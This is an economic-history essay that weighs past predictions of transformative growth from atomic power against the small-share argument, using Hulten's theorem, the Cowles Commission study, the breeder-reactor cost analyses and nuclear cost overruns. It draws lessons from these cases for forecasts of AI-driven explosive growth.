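# Past forecasts of rapid growth from nuclear power, fusion and the internet, and what they imply for AI

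## How does a technology's share of output limit its effect on growth?

Supporters of nuclear power, fusion and the internet expected each to transform the economy. Skeptics of all three have made the small-share argument, that energy and communications are small parts of what a rich country produces, so even a very large improvement in one of them cannot do much for the whole. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he ruled out any change confined to one small sector as the cause of a dramatic speed-up in growth. stpeter.im's *Uncharted Waters* puts US spending at about 2% of income on gas and electricity and 2.5% on communications, and cites these small shares as a reason to doubt that inventions like fusion could do much for the whole economy.

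### Output, productivity and the growth rate

Economists measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. A good is final if nobody uses it up in making something else to sell. Flour that a baker buys does not count separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. The total income people earn from production equals the total buyers spend on final goods and services. Growth figures use real GDP, which leaves out changes in the general level of prices.

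Output can grow because a country uses more labour and capital (machines, buildings, equipment) or because it gets more out of what it has. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, measures the second. Nobody observes it directly. *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (Hulten, 1978) gives the conventional definition of its growth as the growth in real output that remains after subtracting the part due to growth in inputs. If output rises by 3% and the combined quantity of labour and capital by 2%, total factor productivity has risen by about 1%. That remainder includes the effects of new technology and better management, as well as any errors in the data.

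Much of the argument about transforming technologies is about whether they raise the level of output or its rate of growth. Suppose a country's income grows by 2% a year, and a discovery raises its output by an extra 2% once, after which growth returns to its old rate. The country is 2% richer from then on than it would have been, which means it reaches each level of income about a year early. If growth instead rises from 2% to 3% and stays there, the country is about 40% richer after 35 years than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening.

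A one-time gain in productivity can look like a lasting increase in the growth rate for a while. If the gain takes ten years to arrive, growth is slightly faster for those ten years and then falls back. The growth rate stays higher only if productivity keeps rising faster year after year, which requires a continuing source of improvements.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, describes a feedback loop that could accelerate growth. More ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the models he favours, this loop explains why growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years, and it broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Investment alone creates a weaker loop because, although higher output pays for more machines,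 in the standard models each extra machine adds less than the one before if the number of workers and technology stay the same. Cheaper electricity would lead to some extra investment, but it would not by itself restart the loop between people and ideas.

### Hulten's theorem

The small-share argument has a precise form, which Charles Hulten proved in his 1978 paper. In words, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by about that gain times the industry's sales as a fraction of GDP. With gains in several industries at once, the effects add up:

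Δ log Y ≈ λ₁ Δ log A₁ + λ₂ Δ log A₂ + … + λₙ Δ log Aₙ

Here Y is real output, Aᵢ is the productivity of industry i, and λᵢ is that industry's sales divided by GDP. Δ means "change in", and a small change in a variable's logarithm nearly equals the variable's percentage change. The formula holds the country's labour and capital fixed, so total output and total factor productivity change by the same percentage.

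A two-firm economy shows why sales are divided by GDP, even though GDP leaves out sales from one firm to another. A farmer sells all her wheat to a baker for $40, and the baker sells bread to households for $100. GDP is $100 and total sales are $140, so the farm has a weight of 0.4 and the bakery a weight of 1. If the farm becomes 1% more productive, the baker gets 1% more wheat. Wheat makes up 40% of his costs, so bread output rises by about 0.4%. If the bakery becomes 1% more productive, it makes 1% more bread from the same wheat and work. Together the two gains raise output by 1.4%. Weighting the firms by the income they generate, $40 and $60, would give only 1%, because it would leave out the extra bread that a more productive bakery gets from the farmer's wheat.

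These sales shares add up to more than one in any economy where firms buy from each other, and an industry's sales share is normally larger than its share of national income. Published figures for the same industry also differ. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, put US electricity production at roughly 4% of GDP, while David Baqaee, in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), puts it at roughly 3%.

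Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, explains why an industry's sales measure its importance. Suppose an industry becomes 1% more productive and, at first, every worker and every input stays where it is. The industry then makes 1% more of its product. Buyers value each extra unit at its price, so the gain is worth 1% of the industry's sales, and dividing by GDP gives the formula. Workers and materials will then move between industries, but in an efficient economy the last hour of work is already worth as much in one industry as in another, so for a small change this movement adds almost nothing.

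That derivation leans on two assumptions: the change is small, and markets are efficient.

Weighting an industry by its share of sales is accurate only for small changes. When an industry's price falls a long way, its sales share also changes, by an amount that depends on how readily buyers substitute between products, so a calculation using the old share becomes less accurate. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart had about the same sales share as all US electricity production. The formula therefore gives them equal weight, yet few people would expect losing a large part of Walmart to do as much damage as losing a large part of the electricity supply.

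Efficiency means, roughly, that firms compete and that prices equal the cost of making one more unit. When firms charge a markup above that cost, sales no longer measure exactly what an input contributes, and moving workers between firms can change total output. Baqaee reports in EconomicDynamics that removing markups from the US economy of 2015 would have raised total factor productivity by about 20%. Markups don't necessarily make a technology's effect larger than its share suggests, because moving workers can lower output as well as raise it.

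The formula also holds capital fixed, but a more productive economy invests more over time, and the extra machines add to output. Hulten cites his own earlier estimate for the United States from 1948 to 1966. On the conventional measure, productivity grew by 1.42% a year and accounted for 34% of growth. When he also credited productivity with the capital it had made possible, the figures rose to 2.67% and 64%. A forecaster who wants the long-run effect on output, and not just on productivity, might therefore nearly double the formula's result, though it would still be small for an industry with a small share of output.

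### What a 2% share allows

If producers find a way to make an input with sales of 2% of GDP 10% more cheaply, total output gets a one-time gain of about 0.02 × 10%, or 0.2%. If the cost takes ten years to fall, annual growth is about 0.02 percentage points higher during those years. An economy that would have grown at 2.00% a year grows at 2.02%, a difference too small to detect in the national accounts, and then returns to 2.00%.

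Suppose next that the input becomes free, and that people use no more of it than before. The formula applies only to small changes, but the saving is what the input used to cost, about 2% of GDP. Those resources can go to other uses, so the economy ends up about 2% richer, which in the United States is roughly one year's normal growth. In practice people would use more of a free input, and the gain would be larger by an amount that depends on what uses they found for it.

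Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, noted that most of what consumers pay for electricity goes on transporting it, so they would still pay most of their bill even if power stations ran at no cost. He expected near-zero production costs to have only a minor effect on the economy, at least in the short term, until people found new ways of organising the supply and use of power.

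The figure for software is similar. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026) asks what would happen if the United States had an infinite amount of software. Software is about 2% of GDP, and he answers that Americans would be only 2% richer. He argues that production consists of many tasks that depend on each other, so the tasks software does not perform, which he calls weak links, still limit output.

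An industry whose sales stayed at 2% of GDP would have to raise its productivity by more than 60% a year, indefinitely, to add one percentage point to annual economic growth. Computing is the obvious candidate for such rapid improvement. By Hanson's count, computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, or about 40% a year, but economists had trouble finding the effect of computers in the productivity statistics until the late 1990s.

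### General-purpose technologies and explosive growth

An industry's sales may be a poor guide to the effect of a technology that changes how other industries work. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Hulten's theorem counts the gains from such a technology in whichever industry becomes more productive. When power stations cut their costs, the gain is weighted by the size of the electricity industry. When a manufacturer redesigns a factory around electric motors and gets more out of the same workers, the gain is weighted by the size of manufacturing. Electricity's small share of output therefore limits what an economy can gain from cheaper electricity in its existing uses, but it is a much weaker guide to the gains from inventions that electricity makes possible. Anyone who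 forecasts a transformation has to explain where such inventions will come from and how fast they will spread.

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones finds no lasting acceleration after the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors or the internet. He notes that growth might have slowed without these technologies, in which case each helped keep the rate at 2%. That rate is the baseline for judging claims that a new technology will raise growth.

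The boldest claims are about explosive growth, which Davidson defines as total world output growing by more than 30% a year. World output now grows at about 3% a year, so explosive growth would be roughly a tenfold increase in the rate. The American figure of 2% is less comparable because it measures growth per person in a country already at the frontier, while Davidson's threshold includes population growth and poorer countries catching up.

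| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

No modern economy at the frontier has sustained growth close to the rate in the bottom row. Davidson replies that growth has risen tenfold before. On the estimates he uses, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few hundred to reach 3%. The early figures are rough, and he concludes only that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

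A small industry could hardly produce such rapid growth by becoming cheaper. To raise world growth from 3% to 30% on its own, an industry with sales equal to 2% of world output would have to become more than 100,000 times as productive every year, even if its share never shrank. An industry with sales equal to 50% of output would have to become about 60% more productive each year.

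## What was promised for atomic power after 1945, and what did economists reply?

A nuclear reactor produces heat by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. The heat turns water into steam, which drives a turbine, as in a coal-fired power station. In his 1957 paper for Congress, *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, the economist Richard Tybout recalled that the world first knew atomic energy as a weapon, and that scientists responded by stressing that the same fuels and physics could serve civilian industry. Congress wrote these hopes into law, and American diplomats based their proposals for international control on them. The demand for bombs then delayed the civilian work.

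### Promises and cost estimates

Some early promises went far beyond electricity. Makhijani (2004), a critic of nuclear power, writes of "messianic pronouncements" that began at the end of the war. He quotes Alvin Weinberg, a reactor designer who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as saying in 1981 that he himself had something of the spirit of Ayatollah Khomeini. In *Into the Atom Age*, a newspaper column of September 1954, Lynceus called recent atomic research and its first halting industrial uses one of the great turning points in economic history. The column also included a much more cautious forecast from Sir Francis Simon, professor of thermodynamics at Oxford, who expected the world to rely mainly on nuclear fuels by about 2050.

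The people who estimated costs were less excited from the start. In 1946 a group of scientists reported to Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to TIME's *Science* column, they calculated that atomic power would cost 23% more than power from coal at $7 a ton, the price East Coast power companies were paying. They assumed a 75,000-kilowatt version of the reactors at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for bombs, and put its price at $25 million. Nobody had yet built such a plant, so the 23% figure could have been too high or too low.

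That estimate still left atomic power a market where coal was expensive, though competing there was a much smaller promise than supplying power at almost no cost. If coal made up half the cost of coal-fired electricity, for example, its price would have had to rise by 46%, to a little over $10 a ton, for the two kinds of power to cost the same. Coal might already have cost that much in regions far from a coalfield.

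Five years later C. G. Suits, director of research at General Electric, which made power equipment, was blunter. In a passage that Makhijani quotes, he dismissed the idea that the atom would free people from toil and said such talk would draw "loud guffaws" in some of the laboratories working on the problem. He called atomic power "expensive power, not cheap power" and expected its economics to stay unattractive for a long time.

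In 1956 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published the findings of a citizens' panel led by Robert McKinney, a New Mexico newspaper publisher. The panel had interviewed 327 experts and commissioned 50 studies. TIME's *Atomic Energy* report took the findings to mean that a "startling revolution" was close, but noted that the panel had hedged its forecasts. The panel thought that atomic power could compete with conventional power by 1965, and that by 1980 atomic capacity might reach 135 million kilowatts, or 20% of the national total, and the foreign market for reactors might be worth $30 billion. It ruled out atomic airliners and atomic cars, which would have weighed 100,000 pounds each, and thought an atomic locomotive would be no better than a diesel.

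These are forecasts of a large industry, and a large industry need not make a country much richer. If atomic plants produce electricity at the same cost as coal plants, the country gets the same electricity from the same quantity of labour and capital, so total factor productivity doesn't change, however many reactors utilities build. To raise output directly, atomic power had to become cheaper than the alternatives, and the panel's date of 1965 was only for matching their cost. The panel also expected demand for electricity to grow so fast that its numbers imply conventional capacity would more than triple, from about 160 million kilowatts in 1960 to 540 million in 1980.

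The panel found one large saving that manufacturers were already making, which came from radioisotopes rather than power stations. They were spending $1 million a year on these radioactive materials to check welds, castings and cigarettes, and saving $100 million a year in production costs.

### Lewis Strauss and "too cheap to meter"

The most famous promise came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both the weapons programme and civilian reactor development. On 16 September 1954, he told the National Association of Science Writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives.

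Strauss didn't name the source of this electricity, and supporters of nuclear power have since argued that he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, rather than fission. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, made the fullest case in 1980. It pointed out that Strauss championed Project Sherwood, the commission's fusion programme, but could not have mentioned it openly because it was still secret. It also cited the views of former commission staff, a biographer and Strauss's son.

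In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock rejects the defence that Strauss meant fusion. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that he did. The staff who proposed material for the speech wrote about reactors, the new Atomic Energy Act and medical isotopes, and the speech itself dealt with fission.

Strauss's later statements are stronger evidence, and they show that he meant fission. A few days after the dinner, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked him about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", as reactors were then called. He repeated the prediction, compared electricity with water that was too cheap to be metered, and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he stressed that it was a very long-range prospect. If he had meant fusion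 in 1954, he would hardly have applied the phrase to reactors that same week and then called fusion remote a year later.

Few people in the power business took him seriously. The president of the utility Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make it harder for utilities to explain their charges. But William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, featured the phrase in articles and a book. He expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete. James Ramey, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, therefore exaggerated a little when he later said that nobody had taken the statement very seriously.

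Makhijani goes further than Wellock and accuses the government of propaganda that it knew to be false. He says that by 1954 several government and corporate studies had examined the cost of nuclear power, and none had found that it would be cheap. The two agree on that point, since Wellock's account for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also mentions sober assessments inside the Atomic Energy Commission. But Strauss told the science writers that a government body ought not to make predictions and that this one was his own. He repeated the prediction on the radio, which suggests that he believed it.

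The utilities raised much the same objection that Hanson would make in 1998 about the electricity bill, and Makhijani gives figures for it. He writes that if nuclear fuel cost nothing, households and small businesses would still pay 85% of the cost of their electricity, and the largest industrial users would pay 60%. Free fuel would therefore cut bills by 15% to 40%. If electricity sales were 2% of GDP, the immediate saving would be worth 0.3% to 0.8% of GDP.

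Strauss's comparison with water also shows why "too cheap to meter" need not mean cheap. A water company can charge every house a flat fee because one more bath costs it almost nothing, but the fee still has to cover the reservoir and the pipes. The owner of a power station with nearly free fuel might likewise stop metering electricity and still charge a large flat fee to cover the cost of building the station.

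### The Cowles Commission study

Economists had begun to work on these questions before Strauss spoke. In *Some Economic Implications of Atomic Energy*, Walter Isard (1948) called the available cost data inadequate. He compared two estimates for atomic power with the cost of conventional plants, then examined the effects on real output, household consumption and the location of industry. The fullest study came from the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics, a group then at the University of Chicago that specialised in applying mathematics and statistics to economics.

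The Social Science Research Council started the atomic study in 1946, according to *History of the Cowles Commission, 1932–1952* (2009). Jacob Marschak, then the commission's research director, and Sam Schurr led it. Their co-authors were three other economists, including Herbert Simon, and two engineers. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), an early paper in the *American Economic Review*, divided the subject into two questions: how the cost of atomic energy would compare with that of other energy sources, and how its use would affect the economy. The paper dealt only with electricity because generating it seemed likely to be the first important use of a reactor's heat.

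Marschak and Schurr (1950) published the full results in *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power*. The first part compares the costs of atomic and conventional power, the second examines particular industries, and the third discusses economic development. The publisher's summary and a 1949 digest in the *Harvard Business Review* outline the method and the main finding on costs.

The main costs of a kilowatt-hour are fuel and the capital charge, with wages and repairs on top. The owner buys fuel only when the plant runs, but pays the capital charge, the interest and depreciation on the plant, whether it runs or not. According to the digest *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), capital charges were a significant part of the cost of atomic power, but the uranium or thorium fuel was not.

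For example, the plant in the report to Baruch would have cost $25 million for 75,000 kilowatts, or $333 per kilowatt of capacity. Suppose interest and depreciation come to 10% of that each year, or about $33. If the plant runs for 80% of the hours in a year, the capital charge is 4.8 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent). If it runs for only 40% of the hours, the charge doubles to 9.5 mills. Atomic power therefore suited users who needed electricity day and night, and its cost depended heavily on the interest rate.

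Fuel was a tiny expense by comparison. Tybout estimated in 1957 that uranium metal would cost less than 0.02 mills per kilowatt-hour, out of a total of 7 to 10 mills. He assumed that reactors would turn ordinary uranium into new fuel and that a third of all the material would eventually be used. A reactor that burned only uranium 235, the 0.72% of natural uranium that splits readily, would need about 46 times as much metal, which would still cost less than 0.9 mills. Laurence's forecast of very cheap nuclear fuel was thus reasonable for the metal, although making the metal into fuel elements cost extra. But the forecast was of almost no use for predicting the price of electricity, which depended mainly on other costs.

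Most of the costs of an atomic plant were settled once it was built, whereas the price of coal could change from year to year. The economists therefore expected atomic electricity to have the advantage of a stable cost over the life of a plant.

The second part of the study covers aluminium, iron and steel, flat glass, cement, bricks, phosphate fertiliser, fixed nitrogen, chlorine and caustic soda, railways and home heating. The economists looked at energy's share of production costs in each industry and at where the industry might locate. The effect of cheaper energy on an industry depends on that share. If energy makes up 20% of the cost of a metal and the price of energy falls by a quarter, the metal becomes 5% cheaper. If the metal makes up 2% of the cost of a car, the car becomes only 0.1% cheaper.

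Studying each industry separately also reveals technical obstacles that a national average would hide. A steelmaker uses coal partly for its chemical action on the ore, so a cheaper source of heat or electricity can't simply replace it. Tybout, citing the Cowles study, notes that electrolytic methods could get round this, but at a higher cost. Home heating was an important case because it used so much fuel. Tybout reports one estimate that keeping buildings comfortable took 34% of the fuel the United States consumed in 1947.

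Atomic power could change where factories located because its fuel weighs so little. By Tybout's figures, a pound of uranium, fully used, holds as much energy as about 1,260 tons of coal. Coal power is cheapest near a mine and hydroelectric power near a river, but atomic power would cost much the same wherever a power plant could be built. An aluminium maker might then move closer to its ore or its customers. An estimate based only on existing factories would leave out such a move, which would save on transport as well as energy.

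### Herbert Simon's model of the national economy

Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote the 1950 book's chapter on the economy as a whole (pp. 219–247). MIT Press reprinted it in a collection of his papers as *The effects of atomic power on national or regional economies* (Simon, 1982). In *Herbert Simon*, his autobiographical sketch for the Nobel Foundation, he called the project his "real baptism in economic analysis" and recalled using Cobb–Douglas functions and activity analysis. Neither the sketch nor the publisher's summary includes his estimate of the effect on national income, so the numbers below illustrate these two tools and are not his results.

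A Cobb–Douglas function is a formula for how much an economy produces from given inputs. With energy as one of the inputs, it takes this form:

Y = A × K^a × L^b × E^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, E is energy, and A is the general level of technology. The exponent c is energy's share of total cost. If c is 0.02, then 1% more energy raises output by about 0.02%, with the other inputs unchanged. The formula also assumes that when energy becomes cheaper, firms use just enough more of it to keep its share of spending at 2%.

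To find the effect of cheaper energy, let firms buy it at a price p and keep buying until one more unit adds just enough output to pay for itself. They then use an amount E = cY/p. Putting that back into the formula, with labour, capital and technology unchanged, gives:

Y is proportional to p^(−c/(1−c))

When c is 0.02, the exponent is about −0.0204, so halving the price raises output by only 1.4%. Income after paying for energy also rises by 1.4%.

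Activity analysis starts from the opposite assumption about flexibility. Tjalling Koopmans was then developing it at the Cowles Commission, partly from his wartime work on routing empty ships. The economist lists the available processes, each with a fixed recipe of inputs and outputs, and works out which combination gets the most from the country's resources. Atomic power is added to the list as a new recipe. If every other recipe needs the same energy as before, cheaper energy can save no more than the economy was already spending on it, so the gain can't exceed about 2% of income. The gain can be larger if the list includes recipes that use more energy to save labour or materials.

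| Fall in the price of energy | Gain in income, Cobb–Douglas | Gain in income, unchanged recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 2.0% |

The two columns differ little for a moderate fall in price but a lot for an extreme one. In the bottom row of the Cobb–Douglas column, firms use about 110 times as much energy as before. This result assumes that there are uses for that much energy, though somebody would have to invent and build the machines. Even so, a 9.9% gain spread over twenty years would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth.

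No cost estimate of the time implied a fall of 90% or 99%. Makhijani's figures imply that free fuel would cut costs by 15% to 40%, which would raise income by 0.3% to 1.0% in the Cobb–Douglas version. For small changes, both tools give nearly the same answer as Hulten's theorem of 1978. Economists were therefore able to make the small-share argument about atomic power before any commercial plant was running.

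### What atomic power could do for poorer countries

Places where energy was scarce might gain much more than the national average of 1% or less. The last chapter of the Cowles book, also by Simon, considers whether atomic power could help to industrialise what economists then called "backward areas". Atomic power was attractive there because its fuel was light. A country with no coal or large rivers could import a few tons of uranium and would not need a railway to carry millions of tons of coal.

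The study's finding about capital charges weakens this hope, because atomic plants use a lot of capital, and poor countries usually have little capital and plenty of labour. Suppose each unit of electricity takes one machine and three workers with coal, counting the miners, and two machines and one worker with atomic power. In a rich country where a machine costs as much as one worker, coal power costs as much as four workers and atomic power as much as three. In a poor country where a machine costs as much as three workers, coal power costs as much as six workers and atomic power as much as seven.

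Higher interest rates also make atomic power more expensive. If a plant costs $333 per kilowatt of capacity, each extra five percentage points of interest adds nearly $17 per kilowatt a year, or about 2.4 mills per kilowatt-hour if the plant runs 80% of the time. A poor country would also have to give up other things it could build with the money, such as roads, factories and irrigation. Cheap electricity is of limited use without factories to consume it, and Isard listed "cultural and institutional elements" among the influences on where industry would go. Atomic power made most sense in a country that had capital but lacked fuel, which described parts of Western Europe better than most of Africa or Asia.

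### Richard Tybout and the danger of scarce energy

Tybout came at the subject from the other side. He was less interested in what a country would gain if energy became cheaper than in what might happen to its growth if energy ran short. Between 1900 and 1950, he pointed out, real national income in the United States rose 3.83 times and energy consumption rose 3.48 times. Over the same years the average efficiency with which Americans turned fuel into useful energy rose 2.7 times, from about 11% to 30%. Useful energy therefore rose about 9.4 times, or roughly two and a half times for each dollar of income. (Tybout's text gives the 9.4 as the increase per dollar, which appears to be a slip.)

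Tybout also found that people in richer countries used more energy. In 1952 income per person was $43 in Burma and $1,857 in the United States, about 43 times as much, and the average American used about 30 times as much energy. Compared with Haitians, Americans had 29 times the income and used 33 times the energy. Tybout admitted that fuel prices, climate and the mix of industries complicated the comparison, but he thought the connection between income and energy use was unmistakable.

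If energy use had to grow almost as fast as income, continued growth would require much more fuel. Tybout assumed that American output would grow by 2.5% a year, which past experience suggested would raise energy use by about 2.25% a year. He settled on 3% because he expected efficiency to improve more slowly than before, which outweighed the effect of services growing faster than heavy industry. He then added up the energy that each region would need from 1952 to 2000 and compared it with the coal, oil and gas that producers could recover at up to twice the then-current cost.

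| Region | Fuel reserves (trillion kWh) | Energy needed, 1952–2000 (trillion kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,770 | 910 to 1,235 |
| Western and Southern Europe | 1,520 | 445 to 598 |
| Africa | 160 | 84 to 156 |
| Latin America | 130 | 159 to 307 |
| World | 11,660 | 2,860 to 4,660 |

By this estimate, the United States had more than twice the fuel it would need for the rest of the century, and Tybout accepted that North America, Europe, the Soviet bloc and China might reach 2000 without major economic adjustments. He expected trouble in Latin America, Africa, Oceania and most of Asia outside China and the Soviet Union. He warned that the reserve figures could be wrong by a factor of two, and by more in the regions with little fuel.

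Totals of this kind also hid two more immediate problems. Oil and gas supplied over 60% of American energy but made up only about a tenth of the reserves. Western Europe depended on the Middle East for oil and had plenty of coal but could not mine it much faster. In Britain, annual output was likely limited to only 1.32 times consumption at the time. Tybout expected little help from other sources, with hydroelectric and wind power supplying perhaps 1% or 2% of American needs and solar energy another 6% or 7%.

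He thought atomic power could relieve this shortage even if it wasn't cheap. He expected it to eventually match what electricity cost at the time. If coal and oil were going to become more expensive, an energy source that stayed at that price would be worth having, and its value would grow as coal and oil became scarcer.

Tybout's evidence is a weaker answer to the small-share argument than it first appears. Energy use and income can rise together because energy makes growth possible, or because richer people buy more cars and heat more rooms, and his comparisons can't show which explanation is right. Energy can also be a small part of spending even if its use closely tracks income. Suppose energy of all kinds took 5% of national income and its cost doubled, which was the limit Tybout set for his reserves. If people kept using the same amount, they would lose about 5% of their income. That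 would be a serious loss, but spread over fifty years, it would slow growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

The calculation would be very different if the fuel were unavailable at any price. A factory that loses its electricity loses all the output that depended on it, even if electricity was only a few per cent of its costs. Tybout was right that an economy can depend on an input far more than its price suggests. That is a reason to fear losing existing energy supplies, but it doesn't imply that adding more energy at the same or a slightly lower price would make growth accelerate sharply.

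## Why did nuclear power fall short of its forecasts?

American utilities began ordering many large reactors in the mid-1960s, and forecasters quickly raised their forecasts. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* lists forecasts of what US nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The 1962 forecast was 40 gigawatts (GW), where one GW is roughly the capacity of one large reactor. The forecast rose to 95 GW in 1966, 145 GW in 1967 and 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, closest to the 1962 forecast.

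The forecasts for 2000 were off by far more. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear energy, estimated 3,600 GW as the most likely world total. Its *Nuclear Power in Developing Countries* (1977) gave a range of 1,403 to 2,227 GW, and by 1980 the agency expected 1,030 to 1,650 GW.

| Forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 | Forecast (GW) | Outcome (GW) |
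|---|---|---|
| United States: Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | 850 to 1,400 | about 98 |
| World: Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | 2,450 to 3,950 | about 350 |
| World: IAEA, 1974 | 3,600 (maximum 5,300) | about 350 |
| World: IAEA, 1977 | 1,403 to 2,227 | about 350 |
| World: IAEA, 1980 | 1,030 to 1,650 | about 350 |

The forecasts of 1974 rested on a serious argument about cost. The price of oil had just quadrupled, and Goodman and Krymm put the fuel cost of a nuclear plant at no more than 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, against 16 mills for an oil-fired one. A nuclear plant would save about $70 a year per kilowatt of capacity and repay its higher construction cost within three or four years. They thought that, on cost alone, almost every new plant that ran day and night should be nuclear from 1980 on. They expected financing, licensing and public opposition to slow this down, so their main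 forecast gave nuclear power about 40% of world capacity in 2000 rather than 60%. But they compared nuclear power with oil, and countries with plenty of coal, including the United States, had a cheaper alternative.

### The case for the breeder reactor

The Atomic Energy Commission planned to follow these reactors with breeders, which make more fuel than they burn. Ordinary reactors used less than 1% of the energy in natural uranium. A breeder turns the most common form of uranium, uranium-238, into plutonium and then burns the plutonium, so it needs very little fresh uranium.

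The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1969) compared the expected savings from breeder reactors with the cost of the remaining research. The analysts used linear programming to find the cheapest mix of coal and nuclear plants that would meet American electricity demand from 1970 to 2020, first without breeders and then with them. They counted the difference in total cost as the benefit. The commission's *Updated (1970) Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1972) repeated the exercise with newer data and more than doubled the result.

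| | 1969 study | 1972 update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity use in 2000 (trillion kWh) | 8 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Uranium price by 2020 without breeders (per pound) | over $40 | $50 | about $5 in 1970 dollars |
| First commercial breeders | 1984 | 1986 | none |
| Benefit, discounted at 7% | $9.1 billion | $21.5 billion | none |
| Benefit divided by research cost | 3.6 | 9.0 | none |

Of the $12.4 billion increase in the benefit, $6.7 billion came from the higher forecast of demand. Higher coal prices, higher construction costs and changes to the computer program added $7.1 billion, and a higher charge for enriching uranium added $1.2 billion. A two-year delay in the first breeder reactors reduced the benefit by $2.6 billion.

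The assumption about demand was the most clearly wrong. The commission expected electricity use to grow by about 6.5% a year for the rest of the century, but it grew by about 3%. In the update, the benefit fell from $21.5 billion to $14.8 billion if demand was 20% below the forecast. Actual demand in 2000 was 62% below the forecast.

The commission's uranium forecast was almost as bad. It expected miners to exhaust the cheap ore, making ordinary reactors steadily more expensive to fuel. It also ran a case with unlimited uranium at $8 a pound, which it considered artificial and included only as a boundary. In that case the breeder saved $1.2 billion, half the cost of the research. Uranium prices did jump in the 1970s, but in 2020 a pound cost about $30, or roughly $5 in 1970 dollars. The $8 case turned out to be the most realistic, partly because utilities built so few reactors that they needed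 much less uranium than the commission had expected.

If breeders cost 10% more to build than assumed, while other plants cost the same, their projected benefit would fall by half, to about $11 billion. Congress cancelled the American demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983, after its estimated cost had risen severalfold. France built a full-size breeder, Superphénix, and closed it in the late 1990s.

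The discount rate, which converts future savings into today's money, mattered because the research spending came early and most of the savings came decades later. A saving of $100 in fifty years is worth $3.39 today at a rate of 7%, and 28 cents at 12.5%. In the 1969 study, the benefit-cost ratio was 7.8 at 5% and only 0.2 at 12.5%. The commission chose 7% because that was roughly what utilities paid for capital after tax, but acknowledged that some economists favoured the higher pre-tax return. In the update, the breeder's benefits exceeded its costs even at 12.5%, with a ratio of 1.2, so a higher discount rate would not have been enough to reject it. The analysis went wrong because of its forecasts of demand, uranium prices and construction costs.

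Milton Shaw, who ran the programme, warned readers not to treat such calculations as absolute forecasts. But even on the commission's own optimistic assumptions, the gain was modest. In the update's main case, power would cost $2,704 billion without breeders and $2,346 billion with them, before discounting, a saving of 13%. If electricity makes up 2% to 4% of GDP, that saving is worth 0.3% to 0.5% of GDP, or about two or three months of normal economic growth.

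### Why reactors cost so much more than expected

In the mid-1960s, forecasters expected a nuclear plant to cost about $290 per kilowatt of capacity (in 1979 dollars). By 1973 and 1974, the estimate had risen to $680. In the early 1980s, reactors nearing completion were expected to cost about $2,225. Utilities also assumed their plants would run at 80% of capacity, but until 1980 the largest plants averaged only 54% and medium-sized ones 66%.

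The errors in construction cost and output multiplied each other. Suppose interest and depreciation come to 10% of the construction cost each year. A plant that cost $290 per kilowatt and ran at 80% of capacity would have a capital charge of about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. One that cost $2,225 per kilowatt and ran at 60% would have a charge of about 4.2 cents, or ten times as much. American operators later raised their plants' average output to about 90% of capacity, but by then utilities had stopped ordering new ones.

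Part of the increase in plant costs was only apparent, because the first plants were sold for less than they cost to build. Between 1962 and 1966 manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed prices, and analysts later estimated that the manufacturers had absorbed about half the cost. As late as 1970, complete cost records existed for only five plants larger than 500,000 kilowatts. Forecasters nevertheless assumed that costs would fall with experience, even though each new generation of reactors was much bigger than the last and builders kept meeting new engineering problems.

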